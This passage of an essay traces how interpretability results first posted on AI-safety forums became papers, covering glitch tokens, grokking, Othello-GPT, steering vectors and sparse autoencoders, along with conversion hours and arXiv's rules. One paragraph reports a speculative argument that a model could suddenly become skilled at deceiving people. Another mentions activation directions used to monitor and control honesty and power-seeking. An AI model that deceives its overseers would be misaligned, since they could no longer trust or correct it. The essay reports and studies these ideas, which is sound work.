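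The J-lens already has a successor, Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens, which Petrowitsch and colleagues describe. It sorts activations into eight groups, calculates a separate Jacobian for each and gives less weight to the noisy ones. Unlike the J-lens, it requires some questions with known intermediate steps.

As the newer lenses spread, nostalgebraist's post may be cited less even as more people use its idea. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) relies on the Jacobian lens to interpret its results, and credits only Gurnee and colleagues when describing the method. That is normal, but it means that citations understate this post's influence too, although it never became a paper.

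### Glitch tokens

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were fellows in the MATS programme when they posted *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* on LessWrong in February 2023. They found the strange tokens by accident while developing a way to search for inputs that make a model produce a chosen word.

As part of that work, Rumbelow and Watkins grouped the tokens of GPT-J, an open model, by their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the model. Odd strings kept turning up near the centre of the whole set, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and " petertodd", each with a space at the front. The pair then asked versions of GPT-3 to repeat these strings, which a language model can normally do without difficulty, but the models often failed. Asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", one answered "distribute", and other replies were evasive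 or even insulting.

The likely cause is a mismatch between the text used to build the vocabulary and the text used to train the models. Before training a model, developers run a program that builds the vocabulary by finding strings that occur often in a sample of text. They may then train the model on different text. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-J share one vocabulary. In follow-up posts, Rumbelow and Watkins traced several of the strings to the usernames of people on Reddit who were counting towards infinity, one comment at a time. Those names appeared often enough to become tokens, but the training text presumably contained few or none of those pages.

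Training improves a token's embedding only when the token occurs in the text, so the embedding of a token that never appears stays close to its random starting value. This would explain why the strange tokens sat together near the centre. An unseen token is also never the correct next token, so training only ever lowers its score as an output. The model therefore fails when asked to repeat the token, because it has no useful representation of it and has learned never to write it. Under-training accounts for this failure, but the particular replies, such as "distribute", are harder to explain.

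Sander Land and Max Bartolo, then at the AI company Cohere, turned this explanation into an automatic test in *Fishing for Magikarp*. They released the paper as a preprint in May 2024, about 15 months after the post, and presented it later that year at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing.

Their test has three steps. It first finds tokens that ordinary text can never produce, such as fragments of a single character. It then ranks the remaining tokens by how under-trained they look in the model's weights. Depending on the model's design, the sign is either an unusually small embedding or a row in the output matrix that closely resembles the rows of tokens known to be unused. Finally, it prompts the model to repeat each of the 2% of tokens that look most under-trained, and counts a token as under-trained if the model never gives it a probability of at least 1%.

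Land and Bartolo ran the test on open models from several families, including GPT-2, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma, as well as Cohere's own Command R. Typically, between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary was severely under-trained. For a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's, this would mean checking about 1,000 candidates and confirming between 50 and 500. So the problem extended beyond one vocabulary and beyond Reddit usernames. Some tokens fail because the program that builds the vocabulary makes long tokens by joining shorter ones and keeps the pieces. GPT-2, for example, has a token for " TheNitrome", which almost never occurs without "Fan" after it.

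Land and Bartolo credit the forum discovery prominently. They cite Rumbelow and Watkins, put "Magikarp" in the title and call the token "infamous" in the abstract, which assumes many readers already know the story. The discovery's strangeness and the name "glitch tokens" no doubt helped it spread. It was also very easy to check, so researchers did not have to trust two authors they had never heard of. In early 2023 anyone could type one of the strings into ChatGPT and see the result, and researchers could also download GPT-J and inspect its embeddings.

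Academics could apply the method in nostalgebraist's post unchanged to a new model. Rumbelow and Watkins's post offered only an observation and a plausible explanation, so Land and Bartolo had to design their own test before anyone could use the observation routinely.

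## What does it take to turn a post into a paper?

The people who came up with the logit lens and found the glitch tokens left the papers to others. Neel Nanda wrote his paper himself, with help, and publicly described the process. It began as *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022), a forum post of 15 August 2022 about how a small network learns to add. Nanda had left Anthropic and was working independently on a grant from the charitable arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. arXiv rejected the post twice before ICLR accepted a rewritten version.

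### Adding with waves

Researchers at OpenAI discovered grokking in networks they had trained on small arithmetic tasks. One such task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, so 9 + 5 = 2. The network quickly learns its training examples but gets nearly all problems outside the training set wrong. If training goes on long enough, it abruptly starts answering those correctly too.

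Tom Lieberum worked on the early stages of the project, and Nanda did the rest. Lieberum showed that a single-layer network was enough to produce grokking and noticed that its activations rose and fell periodically. The network added two numbers on a clock with 113 hours, and it trained on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. It received every number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 4 comes after 3.

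Nanda found that the trained network treats each number as a position on a circle and adds by rotating. On a simplified clock with five hours (*p* = 5), adding *a* = 3 and *b* = 4 gives 2, because 7 is one full turn plus 2.

The network first converts each number to an angle. An hour is a fifth of a circle, or 72°, so 3 sits at 216° and 4 at 288°. The network stores each angle as its cosine and sine, which are about (−0.81, −0.59) for 3 and (0.31, −0.95) for 4.

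Next it has to add the two angles using only those four numbers. Two identities from school trigonometry do this:

cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*

The results are −0.81 and 0.59, the cosine and sine of 144°. The angles add up to 504°, but cosine and sine repeat every 360°, so there's no need to subtract the full turn.

Finally, the network gives every possible answer *c* a score, which it can calculate from the same ingredients with one more identity:

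score = cos(2π(*a* + *b* − *c*)/5)

Here 2π is a full turn, measured in radians.

| Possible answer *c* | *a* + *b* − *c* | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | −0.81 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 3 | −0.81 |

The score peaks at *c* = 2, where *a* + *b* − *c* is exactly one turn of the clock.

Converting numbers to angles is easy for a network, since there are only 113 of them and it can learn the right values for each. Multiplying is harder, because most of what a network does is add and rescale. Nanda traced part of the multiplication to neurons that pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. When such a neuron receives 0.5 + cos *x* + cos *y*, its output is roughly

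0.71 + 0.70 cos *x* + 0.70 cos *y* + 0.43 cos *x* cos *y*

The last term is a product, although the network only added things up. Later steps cancel the terms it doesn't need.

On a clock with 113 hours, a single wave barely separates the correct answer from a near miss. If one hour is 1/113 of a circle, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by one scores 0.998. The network therefore runs the same calculation at several speeds and adds the scores. At speed *k*, each hour moves *k*/113 of the way round the circle. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), the paper that grew out of the post, gives an example. At speed 14, an answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998, but at speed 35 it scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. The network in the post used five speeds. The number and choice of speeds seemed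 arbitrary and varied from one training run to the next.

To check this account, Nanda replaced the network's output with a weighted sum of the five waves. The sum explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. It also predicted better than the network did, lowering the loss, a measure of prediction error, from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. This was probably because the network still had some remnants of memorised answers, which the replacement left out.

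Nanda could then look for the waves at each stage of training. One measure, called excluded loss in the post, removes the waves from the output and tests the network on its training examples. This should barely affect a network that has memorised the answers, but one that depends on the waves should do much worse. The drop in performance started to grow after about 1,000 passes through the training data and kept growing smoothly, while performance on new questions did not improve until roughly 9,000 passes. So the network had been building the general method for thousands of passes before its answers to new questions improved.

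Nanda's explanation for the delay was more speculative. Training included weight decay, which constantly pushes the network's weights towards zero. Memorising thousands of answers takes larger weights than one general method, so weight decay favours the method. But memorising helps straight away, whereas the method helps only once its parts work together. On this account, the network memorises first, gradually shifts to the waves, and discards the memorised answers once the waves work well enough to replace them.

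### Two rejections from arXiv

The post was popular on LessWrong, whose index page for the subject, *Interpretability (ML & AI)*, lists it with 375 points and 48 comments. Soon afterwards, another user argued that many forum posts could easily go on arXiv, since an author could just save a post as a PDF and submit it, perhaps in less than an hour.

Nanda tried this, printing the post to PDF and uploading it. arXiv's moderators declined it as a "Blog post", a content type arXiv does not accept. Other commenters blamed the formatting, and one reported that Tom Dietterich, an arXiv moderator, had apparently thought well of the analysis itself. Nanda had meanwhile been paying someone about $200 to convert the post to LaTeX, the typesetting system most machine learning papers use, but arXiv rejected that version too. Nanda gave up for the time being and said the episode counted against the idea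 that putting a post on arXiv was easy.

Nanda did not report a reason for the second rejection. Layout alone can't have been the reason, unless the LaTeX version still looked unusual. The text may have been part of the problem. The post is in the first person, labels some of its sections as speculation that "could easily be totally wrong", and advertises for a research assistant. Under its current moderation rules, arXiv asks for a sufficiently neutral tone as well as properly prepared sections, figures and references.

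arXiv's moderation seems to be a formality for authors with many papers there but hard to predict for everyone else. Steven Byrnes, a researcher at a nonprofit, paid someone to turn a long series of posts on brain-like AI into a PDF. arXiv rejected it without saying why, so he put it on OSF, a repository that takes a wider range of material. He guessed that the reason might have been the single-column layout, the casual tone and funny pictures, or the mix of disciplines. But arXiv accepted an AI risk modelling project's report, which was made without LaTeX and used screenshots for its diagrams. A commenter with 28 papers on arXiv had never had a problem and usually needed less than 15 minutes to submit one.

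A LessWrong developer had almost finished a feature to export posts as academic-looking PDFs, and offered to complete it if enough people wanted it. After Nanda's second rejection, it was doubtful that the feature would get many posts accepted.

### What changed between the post and the paper

Nanda had the main result in August 2022. ICLR's deadline was in late September, which left about six weeks to prepare a submission. The paper appeared on arXiv in January 2023, and ICLR lists it as an oral presentation and a "top 25% paper".

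The conversion depended heavily on people with academic experience. Two of the new co-authors were at Berkeley. Lawrence Chan was a doctoral student, and Jacob Steinhardt was a professor who also worked on the tuned lens. Nanda found academic conventions tedious and later thanked Chan for doing almost all the work of meeting them. Two people from FAR AI, the alignment nonprofit, helped substantially with editing. An independent researcher who didn't know any academics would have had to do all this alone or hire someone.

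The paper also has a different focus. The post mainly claimed that grokking is closely related to phase changes, which are sudden jumps in what a network can do during training. The paper is about emergent behaviour, which many machine learning researchers were already trying to explain: abilities that seem to appear abruptly as models grow or train for longer. It argues that researchers who understand a network's mechanism can define a progress measure, a number that rises or falls steadily before the ability shows in the network's behaviour. The post had already called one such number, excluded loss, a progress measure in passing, but Steinhardt suggested building the paper around the idea.

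Most of the new material is checks. In the post, Nanda had looked closely at one network and admitted he had examined others only informally. For the paper, the team trained four more from different random starting points. All four used waves, at three or four speeds each, and did worse than random guessing once the team removed the waves. The team also tried clocks with 53 and 109 hours, networks with two layers, and different amounts of training data. All of these networks learned some version of the method, though it described some better than others, with the waves explaining between about 64% and 99% of the variation in the scores.

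The paper gives totals for claims that the post illustrated with individual neurons. Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 responded almost entirely to a single speed, and replacing each of these with a simple formula raised the loss by only 3%. The paper also tests alternatives to weight decay, because Nanda had listed testing only weight decay as a limitation of the post. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never grokked. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, could replace weight decay, but another common penalty on large weights could not.

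Some claims became tidier or more cautious in the paper. The post described four overlapping stages of training, while the paper has three consecutive ones. The network memorises answers for the first 1,400 passes, forms the waves until pass 9,400, and clears out the memorised answers until pass 14,000. The post said its results disproved the idea that a network wanders at random until it finds the general method. The paper makes the same point more mildly, in an appendix. Its discussion also acknowledges that the analysis took a lot of manual work, that the measures apply to one toy task, and that they can't predict when the sudden improvement will come.

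The paper's discussion leaves out the post's case for why the work matters to alignment. Nanda had suggested that if dangerous abilities arrive as phase changes, a model might go from never trying to deceive people to deceiving them very well, with no clumsy attempts in between to serve as a warning. The post called this highly speculative and admitted that the real reason for the project was that Nanda got hooked on a puzzle while on holiday. Reviewers would probably have objected to the argument, and the paper is more convincing without it. But Alignment Forum readers had come for that kind of discussion, and someone who reads only the paper's main text would hardly know that it came out of alignment research.

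The theories about why such abilities form so suddenly were moved to Appendix E, which Nanda regretted, since they were among the more interesting parts. Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind still cited the appendix when they surveyed existing explanations of grokking later in 2023. In their own theory, a mechanism that memorises competes inside the network with one that generalises, and the second needs smaller weights to produce equally strong outputs. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the theory correctly predicted two new effects, including "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned to generalise goes back to memorising. The same review still describes grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely.

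About a year later, Nanda thought the writing, ideas and experiments had all become much better during preparation for ICLR, largely because of Chan. He was unsure whether the process had been worth it, since less than half of the benefit to the field seemed to come from the conference. Some of the improvement might have happened without reviewers, because two months with a careful co-author would help most posts.

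Forum readers had made smaller contributions. One noticed that a sentence in the post about the network's errors on new data had "low" where it should have had "high". Another argued that the sudden shift was a side effect of the particular training algorithm, then tested it five months later, found that the argument failed, and withdrew it in an edit to the comment.

### Starting from an academic paper

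Nanda's next well-known post took much less work, and it began with somebody else's paper. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li, a doctoral student at Harvard, and colleagues trained a small GPT-style model on Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board and flip the discs they trap. They gave the model only lists of moves from random legal games, never the board itself, and it learned to predict the next legal move.

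Li and colleagues then trained 64 probes, one for each square, to read from the model's activations whether the square was black, white or empty. Probes that were themselves small networks did this accurately, but linear probes, which compute a weighted sum like the truth probe in the first section, did badly. The model apparently represented the board, but in a complicated form. This didn't fit the suspicion of many interpretability researchers that networks store most information in a way that a weighted sum can read.

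In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, posted in March 2023, Nanda showed that linear probes do work if they classify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. The model has to predict moves for both players, and the rules are the same for each, so the legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player about to move, whatever their colour. The model therefore records a black disc as "mine" when black is about to move and "yours" when white is.

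The original linear probes failed because a disc's colour depends on the product of two values. Let *m* be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let *t* be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc is black when *m* × *t* = 1 and white when *m* × *t* = −1. A linear probe can only add multiples of *m* and *t*, and no such sum gives their product. The more complicated probes succeeded because a small network can approximate that product. They were recovering the colour from information that the model had stored quite simply.

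*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), by a different team, gives probe accuracy for each of the model's eight layers. With the "mine" and "yours" labels, a linear probe classified 90.8% of squares correctly at the first layer and 99.5% at each of the last three.

Nanda described the post as an experiment in doing research fast. The main results took about 20 hours over two and a half days, but the write-up took much longer. Nanda had an employer again by then, but described the work as a personal project. Nanda also warned in the post that some of the finer details were probably wrong.

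The project could go so quickly because Li had released the model and the data. Li and two other academics, Martin Wattenberg and David Bau, also commented on the work before Nanda posted it. Wattenberg, a Harvard professor and one of Li's co-authors, then wrote it up with Nanda and Andrew Lee, a doctoral student. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) presented the result that December at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models. Unlike many workshops, BlackboxNLP publishes its papers in formal proceedings.

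The paper, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, adds more evidence that the model uses these labels. When the team added a list of numbers to the activations to change a disc from "yours" to "mine", the model's moves changed to match the altered board. They also worked out how the model detects empty squares, and found that it uses a similarly simple form to store which discs a move has just flipped. Towards the end of a game, the model seemed to use more than one method of finding legal moves. Academics have continued to work on the question, and *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) discusses the "mine" and "yours" result before testing the original claim with different methods.

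The grokking team had to find a question that would interest academics and then write for them. The Othello post answered a question that Li and colleagues had already raised in a published paper, so academics didn't need to be persuaded that it mattered. This suggests that a post is easier to convert when it responds to a recent paper, especially if the paper's authors are willing to help. But nobody published how many hours the Othello conversion took, so we can't be sure that it took little work.

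### Hours and money

Few authors track how long converting a post takes. Most of the available figures come from David Manheim, a policy researcher, who listed the time spent on three papers in the same discussion where Nanda reported the rejections.

The earliest example is about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. Scott Garrabrant of MIRI had posted a taxonomy of four ways this can happen.

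- In the *regressional* case, results reflect luck as well as ability, so choosing the top scorers also means choosing the luckiest.
- In the *extremal* case, results track ability well over the usual range, but the relationship breaks down at the very top.
- In the *causal* case, someone raises the results in a way that does nothing for ability, for example by telling pupils the answers.
- In the *adversarial* case, someone with other goals games the measure, like a school that removes its weakest pupils before the exam.

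Manheim, who disagreed with parts of the post, pushed to make it a paper, and the two published *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* in 2018. The second paper sets out the arguments for and against agent foundations, the theoretical work on notions such as agent and goal. It came from a post by Issa Rice, who had worked with Manheim on the project on modelling AI risk. The third paper is that project's report.

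| Project | Work on the original | Work on the conversion | Result at the time of the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodhart taxonomy | Well under 300 hours, plus about 50 of comments and discussion | About 100 hours among several people | 7 citations in the first year, 50 more since |
| Case for agent foundations | Probably under 20 hours of writing | 89 hours logged by Rice, plus 20–60 by Manheim | No citations yet |
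| Report on modelling AI risk | 1,000–3,000 hours for the whole project | A few dozen hours of editing, costing about $2,000 | No citations yet |
| Grokking post, LaTeX version | Not recorded | About $200 | Rejected by arXiv |

Only the 89-hour figure comes from a log. Manheim had guessed about 100 hours for that paper, then added up both authors' time and was surprised to get closer to 150. Other people's guesses are probably too low as well.

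Turning the post into the agent foundations paper took at least five times as long as writing the post, although Rice had done most of the reading and thinking during the modelling project. At 40 hours a week, the 150 hours spent getting from post to preprint come to almost four weeks, or about a seventh of a six-month grant, excluding conference review.

Some of that time improved the work. Manheim thought the additional writing, figures and references were worthwhile, and the Goodhart paper also covers points on which its authors had disagreed. In Manheim's view, switching to a scholarly style and fixing margins and diagrams in LaTeX added nothing of substance. Language models can now do much of the typesetting, so it probably takes less time, but they help less when authors disagree about the content.

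The citation figures show how uncertain the benefit of writing a paper is. The two later papers had come out only the year before, so it was early to judge them, and the Goodhart paper had also started slowly. Manheim still considered the agent foundations paper worthwhile because it gave people a more authoritative reference for the arguments.

Another commenter thought that far fewer posts should go through this process, and suggested as a rule of thumb that a post that took less than 300 hours probably shouldn't go on arXiv. The commenter said that moderators had told some professors they would likely reject work at the level of a Stanford undergraduate team project, and that a researcher's first project usually isn't good enough. The rule would protect the moderators' goodwill, but hours are a poor measure of value. Manheim pointed out that the Goodhart post had taken much less than 300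 hours. The core Othello results took 20 hours and overturned a conclusion in a paper that ICLR had accepted.

### arXiv's rules since 2022

arXiv has tightened its rules several times since Nanda's rejections, mainly because language models have made papers so much quicker to produce. The changes affect authors without an affiliation in different ways, and some hardly affect them at all.

In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already reviewed and accepted them. Workshop review usually isn't enough. arXiv does not regard this as a new rule, according to the AI news site The Decoder, because such papers were never officially on its list of accepted types and moderators had let them in at their discretion. The change doesn't affect ordinary research papers, including those about the social effects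 of technology.

The grokking paper would therefore face no new obstacle, but the agent foundations paper might, since moderators could easily class a survey of arguments as a review or a position paper. Much forum research consists of arguments like these. Posting a preprint used to be the first and easiest way for forum researchers to reach an academic audience, but now they may need to get such a paper through peer review before they can post it. Academics face the same requirement, but they usually have colleagues who know which journals would consider the paper.

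arXiv next changed its endorsement rules, which check that a new author belongs to the research community. In 2022, a first-time author might need an established arXiv author in the field to vouch for them, but an academic email address was often enough. Since January 2026, a new author has needed either an endorsement or both an academic email address and an earlier co-written arXiv paper in the same field.

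Independent researchers rarely had an academic address, so the formal requirement has barely changed for them. New doctoral students have lost the advantage that such an address gave them. The change could still hurt independent researchers indirectly, because established authors presumably now get more endorsement requests and may be less willing to endorse a stranger. Fellows in a programme such as MATS are better placed, since a mentor can often endorse them or co-write the paper.

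In May 2026, arXiv announced that it would ban authors whose submissions clearly show that nobody checked text from a language model. The evidence might be a reference to a paper that doesn't exist, or a leftover offer from the model to revise its summary. Using a language model to convert a post is an obvious way to save some of Rice's 89 hours, but people who do this now have to check each reference by hand. Their co-authors have a strong reason to check too, because the ban applies to every listed author.

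In the most recent change, arXiv announced on 1 October 2026 that each person could submit only two new papers a month. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, and arXiv called the limit a stopgap. No one may have more than three active submissions, and after a paper's fifth version its author can replace it only once a week.

Very few independent researchers finish more than two papers in a month, so the limit of two submissions a month will never affect most of them. It would slow down somebody converting a backlog of old posts, since a dozen would take six months. In the 2022 discussion, a commenter asked whether other people could pick out the best posts, format them and submit them, so that the authors had nothing to do. That would now be harder, because one volunteer could submit at most 24 papers a year.

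arXiv's general rules on moderation may matter more than any of these changes. Moderators can decline research proposals and course projects, or work that they think needs a lot of revision, and they don't give feedback. They can ask an author to build up a conventional publication record first. An author can appeal, but arXiv may then require a journal to accept the paper before it reconsiders. It also tells authors whose work it has declined to expect closer scrutiny of later submissions, so uploading a rough PDF just to see what happens, as Nanda did, could now make it harder to get the finished paper accepted.

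## When did forum researchers and academics find the same thing?

Turning a forum post into a paper takes months, and in that time another group may publish the same result. Something like this happened with two of the most widely used interpretability methods. Researchers posted one on the forums in December 2022 and the other in May 2023, and by October 2023 university and company researchers had published close relatives of both. The later researchers may have rediscovered the methods independently or picked them up from the forums, or both groups may have drawn on the same older work without knowing of each other.

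### Telling rediscovery from borrowing

Publication dates can rule out some explanations, but they show only when the work ended. If a paper appears a few weeks after a forum post, its experiments were almost certainly under way before the post went up, while a gap of a year leaves plenty of time to borrow from the post. We need to know when each group started, but few groups publish that. We usually have to infer it from submission deadlines, earlier papers by the same people, or a remark about when they ran the experiments.

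A citation proves that the second group knew of the first group's work by the time it finished writing, but not that the idea came from there, because researchers often discover related work late or add it when a reviewer asks. Acknowledgements can be more informative, since someone thanked for comments on a post has usually read it before it was published. If the two works share an author, the second is probably not an independent discovery. Looser contacts, such as a common colleague, show only that the second group could have heard of the idea.

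How closely the methods match, and in which details, also helps show whether one group borrowed from the other. Two groups that both subtract one average from another may have had the same fairly obvious idea independently. Borrowing is more likely if they also share something arbitrary, such as an odd name or a mistake. If they agree on the central formula but differ in everything around it, they probably found it separately.

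### Steering vectors

In May 2023, Alex Turner and four collaborators posted a method for changing what a language model writes by adding numbers to its activations. A grant from the Long-Term Future Fund paid for the work, and Turner and one collaborator later gave their affiliation as "independent researcher". The team released a paper version, *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), in August.

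They worked with GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. They ran the model on the prompt "Love", saved the activations at one layer, did the same for "Hate", and subtracted the second set from the first. The result is a steering vector. When the model then processed a new text, they added a multiple of the vector at the same layer:

new activation = *h* + *c*(*h*_A − *h*_B)

Here *h* is the activation for the new text, *h*_A and *h*_B are the activations for "Love" and "Hate", and *c* sets the strength. In a toy model with three numbers per activation and *c* = 5, the calculation could look like this.

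| | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Love", *h*_A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| "Hate", *h*_B | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Difference | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| New text, *h* | 4 | −6 | 1 |
| *h* + 5 × difference | 4 | 4 | 6 |

Suppose the new text is "I hate you because you're a". We can see the effect by scoring two possible next words directly from these numbers, as the logit lens does. If the output matrix's row for "coward" is (1, −1, 0) and its row for "wonderful" is (0, 1, 1), then before the change "coward" scores 10 and "wonderful" scores −5. After the change, "wonderful" scores 10 and "coward" scores 0.

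Subtracting "Hate" from "Love" removes whatever the two prompts have in common. The first number is 3 for both, perhaps because both are single capitalised words. Adding five times "Love" alone would raise the first number from 4 to 19, a large change that has nothing to do with love. Turner's team found that using "Love" without "Hate" worked poorly.

With the pair, the real model continued "I hate you because" with "you're a wonderful person". A vector for weddings made sentences about weddings easier for the model to predict, and when the team added it at layers 10 to 17 of 48, sentences about shipping got no harder to predict. The team also reported failures, such as spending about an hour trying to find a vector that made the model speak French without success. A commenter soon built one that produced bad French.

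A year earlier, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) had done something similar with the smallest GPT-2 in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. Two of the three worked at the Allen Institute for AI. For each sentence, they started with a random vector and adjusted it in small steps, by gradient descent, so that adding it to the model's activations would make the model write exactly that sentence. This worked almost perfectly in the middle layers, scoring above 99 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap between texts, but scored only 34 at the input layer.

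Subramani and colleagues then used these vectors to turn positive reviews into negative ones. They averaged the vectors of 100 negative sentences, subtracted the average for 100 positive sentences, and added a multiple of the difference to the vector of a positive review. When they added twice the difference, "the taste is excellent!" became "the taste is unpleasant."

The two methods use the same formula but get their vectors differently. Subramani and colleagues had to fit a vector to every sentence, including the one they wanted to change, while Turner's team only had to run the model on two prompts. Turner's team described the 2022 paper as the closest earlier work and claimed only to be the first to avoid the fitting.

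Turner's team probably did not get the idea from the 2022 paper. Earlier in 2023, Turner and others had studied a network that steers a mouse through a maze towards cheese. They compared its activations for the same maze with and without the cheese, and subtracting the difference made the mouse behave as if the cheese weren't there. When they moved on to language models, they first called the technique "algebraic value editing". The term "steering vector" matches the 2022 paper, which would normally suggest borrowing, but they may have picked it up during their literature search. This history is the team's own account. Image researchers had used the same subtraction since at least 2016, when one of them made generated faces smile by adding the average of smiling faces minus the average of the others. Turner's team cited that work too.

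Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the grokking paper, commented on the post (as jsteinhardt) that the team had adapted "well-explored ideas" to a use that interested them. He thought fitting a vector and averaging activations were nearly the same, because averaging amounts to roughly one step of gradient descent. He may be right mathematically, but this understates the practical difference. Turner's team needed only a few minutes to find most of their vectors, so many more people could try the method.

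In June 2023, weeks after the post, Kenneth Li and four colleagues at Harvard published *Inference-Time Intervention*, which used a related method to make models give true answers more often. They trained a probe on each of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, to find which heads best separated true answers from false ones. For the best heads, they subtracted the average activation for false answers from the average for true ones, and added a multiple of the difference as the model wrote each word. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of truthful answers from a model called Alpaca rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. Adding a larger multiple made the model more truthful but less helpful, because replies such as "I have no comment" count as truthful.

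Li's group probably developed its method independently. It submitted the paper to NeurIPS, whose deadline that year fell within days of Turner's post, so the experiments must have been largely finished by then. Li had already edited activations in the 2022 Othello paper, to change which moves the model predicted were legal. The methods also differ, since Turner's team used two short prompts and did not target specific attention heads.

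Li and colleagues cite both Subramani's paper and Turner's work, but they could have added the citation to Turner while revising. The idea could also have passed between the groups through Neel Nanda, who had discussed Othello with Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, that March and gave Turner's team feedback on their post. There is no evidence that it did, but we can't rule it out without a draft or a dated experiment log.

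*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), a much longer study published in October 2023, could not have been an independent rediscovery in any strict sense. It cites Turner's "series of blog posts" along with the preprint. Its last author, Dan Hendrycks, had commented on Turner's post in May and pressed the team to compare their method with earlier work. The paper's 21 authors worked mainly at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and at American universities.

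Zou and colleagues did much more than the post did. They asked a model to judge how much of a concept, such as honesty, a text contained, and collected its activations over many examples to find a direction for the concept. They used these directions to monitor and control a model, for concepts including honesty, emotion and the pursuit of power. Their method's accuracy on TruthfulQA was 18.1 percentage points higher than the unmodified model's. The citation is clear uptake, but it's unclear whether the post prompted the project, because they don't say when they began it.

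| Date | Work | Where the direction comes from | Which of the others it cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Subramani and colleagues | Vectors fitted to sentences, then averaged and subtracted | None |
| May 2023 | Turner's forum post | Activations for two prompts, subtracted | Subramani |
| June 2023 | Li and colleagues | Average for true answers minus average for false ones | Subramani, Turner |
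| August 2023 | Turner and colleagues | Same as the post | Subramani, Li |
| October 2023 | Zou and colleagues | Activations over many contrasting examples | Turner, Li |

The paper version of the post did less well in peer review than in citations. Gavin Leech, then at the University of Bristol, joined the team to help write it. Leech's website links to an ICLR review page for the paper but still lists it as a preprint, so ICLR evidently didn't publish it. The site puts Leech's contribution alone at 190 hours, which is more than both authors together spent turning the agent foundations post into a paper.

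The team later revised the paper, added an author and changed the title to *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. The new abstract cites Subramani's paper for the term "steering vector", a credit that the post had put in an appendix.

A successor, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, did get through review, and ACL, a leading conference on language processing, published it in 2024. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues wrote it, with Turner as last author. Their method averages the difference over many pairs of examples instead of using one pair, and adds the average at every position after the user's prompt. Averaging makes the vector less dependent on the wording of any one prompt and brings the method closer to the one Li's group used.

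### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders address a different problem. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. In September 2022, researchers at Anthropic argued that superposition causes this. In their account, a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as "this text is in Arabic") than it has neurons by giving each feature its own mixture of neurons, called a direction. The mixtures overlap, but they interfere little with each other as long as only a few features are active at once.

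A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to understand, and it has two parts. The encoder turns an activation *x* into a longer list *f*, with one number for each possible feature:

*f* = ReLU(*E x* + *b*)

*E* is a matrix, *b* is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the list:

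*x̂* = *D f*

Each column of *D* is a direction, and the decoder adds up the directions in the proportions that *f* gives. Training adjusts *E*, *b* and *D* to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(|*f*₁| + |*f*₂| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total size of the numbers in *f*, so it pushes most of them to zero. λ determines how much the penalty counts.

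Suppose an activation has two numbers and the decoder has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The decoder can reconstruct the activation (3, 4) perfectly from 3 of the first direction and 4 of the second, or from 5 of the third. The penalty is 7λ for the first reconstruction and 5λ for the second, so training favours the one that uses a single feature.

The penalty also tends to make the autoencoder slightly underestimate how strongly a feature is active. With λ = 1, the loss in this example is lowest when the third feature is 4.5 instead of 5, because lowering it to 4.5 reduces the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error.

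Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, proposed this method on the forum in December 2022. In Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, they first made artificial activations from directions they had chosen, with twice as many directions as dimensions. Some directions were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. The autoencoder recovered the chosen directions almost completely, even when they gave it up to eight times as many slots as it needed. This slightly surprised them, since an autoencoder could in principle reconstruct the data well from the wrong directions.

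They then tried the method on a small language model, where nobody knows the true features. Their diagnostic plots looked so different from those for the artificial data that they couldn't tell whether it had worked. They described the results as preliminary and incomplete, and few conferences would have accepted a paper in that state. They posted the results anyway so that other people could start using the method.

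### Earlier dictionary learning

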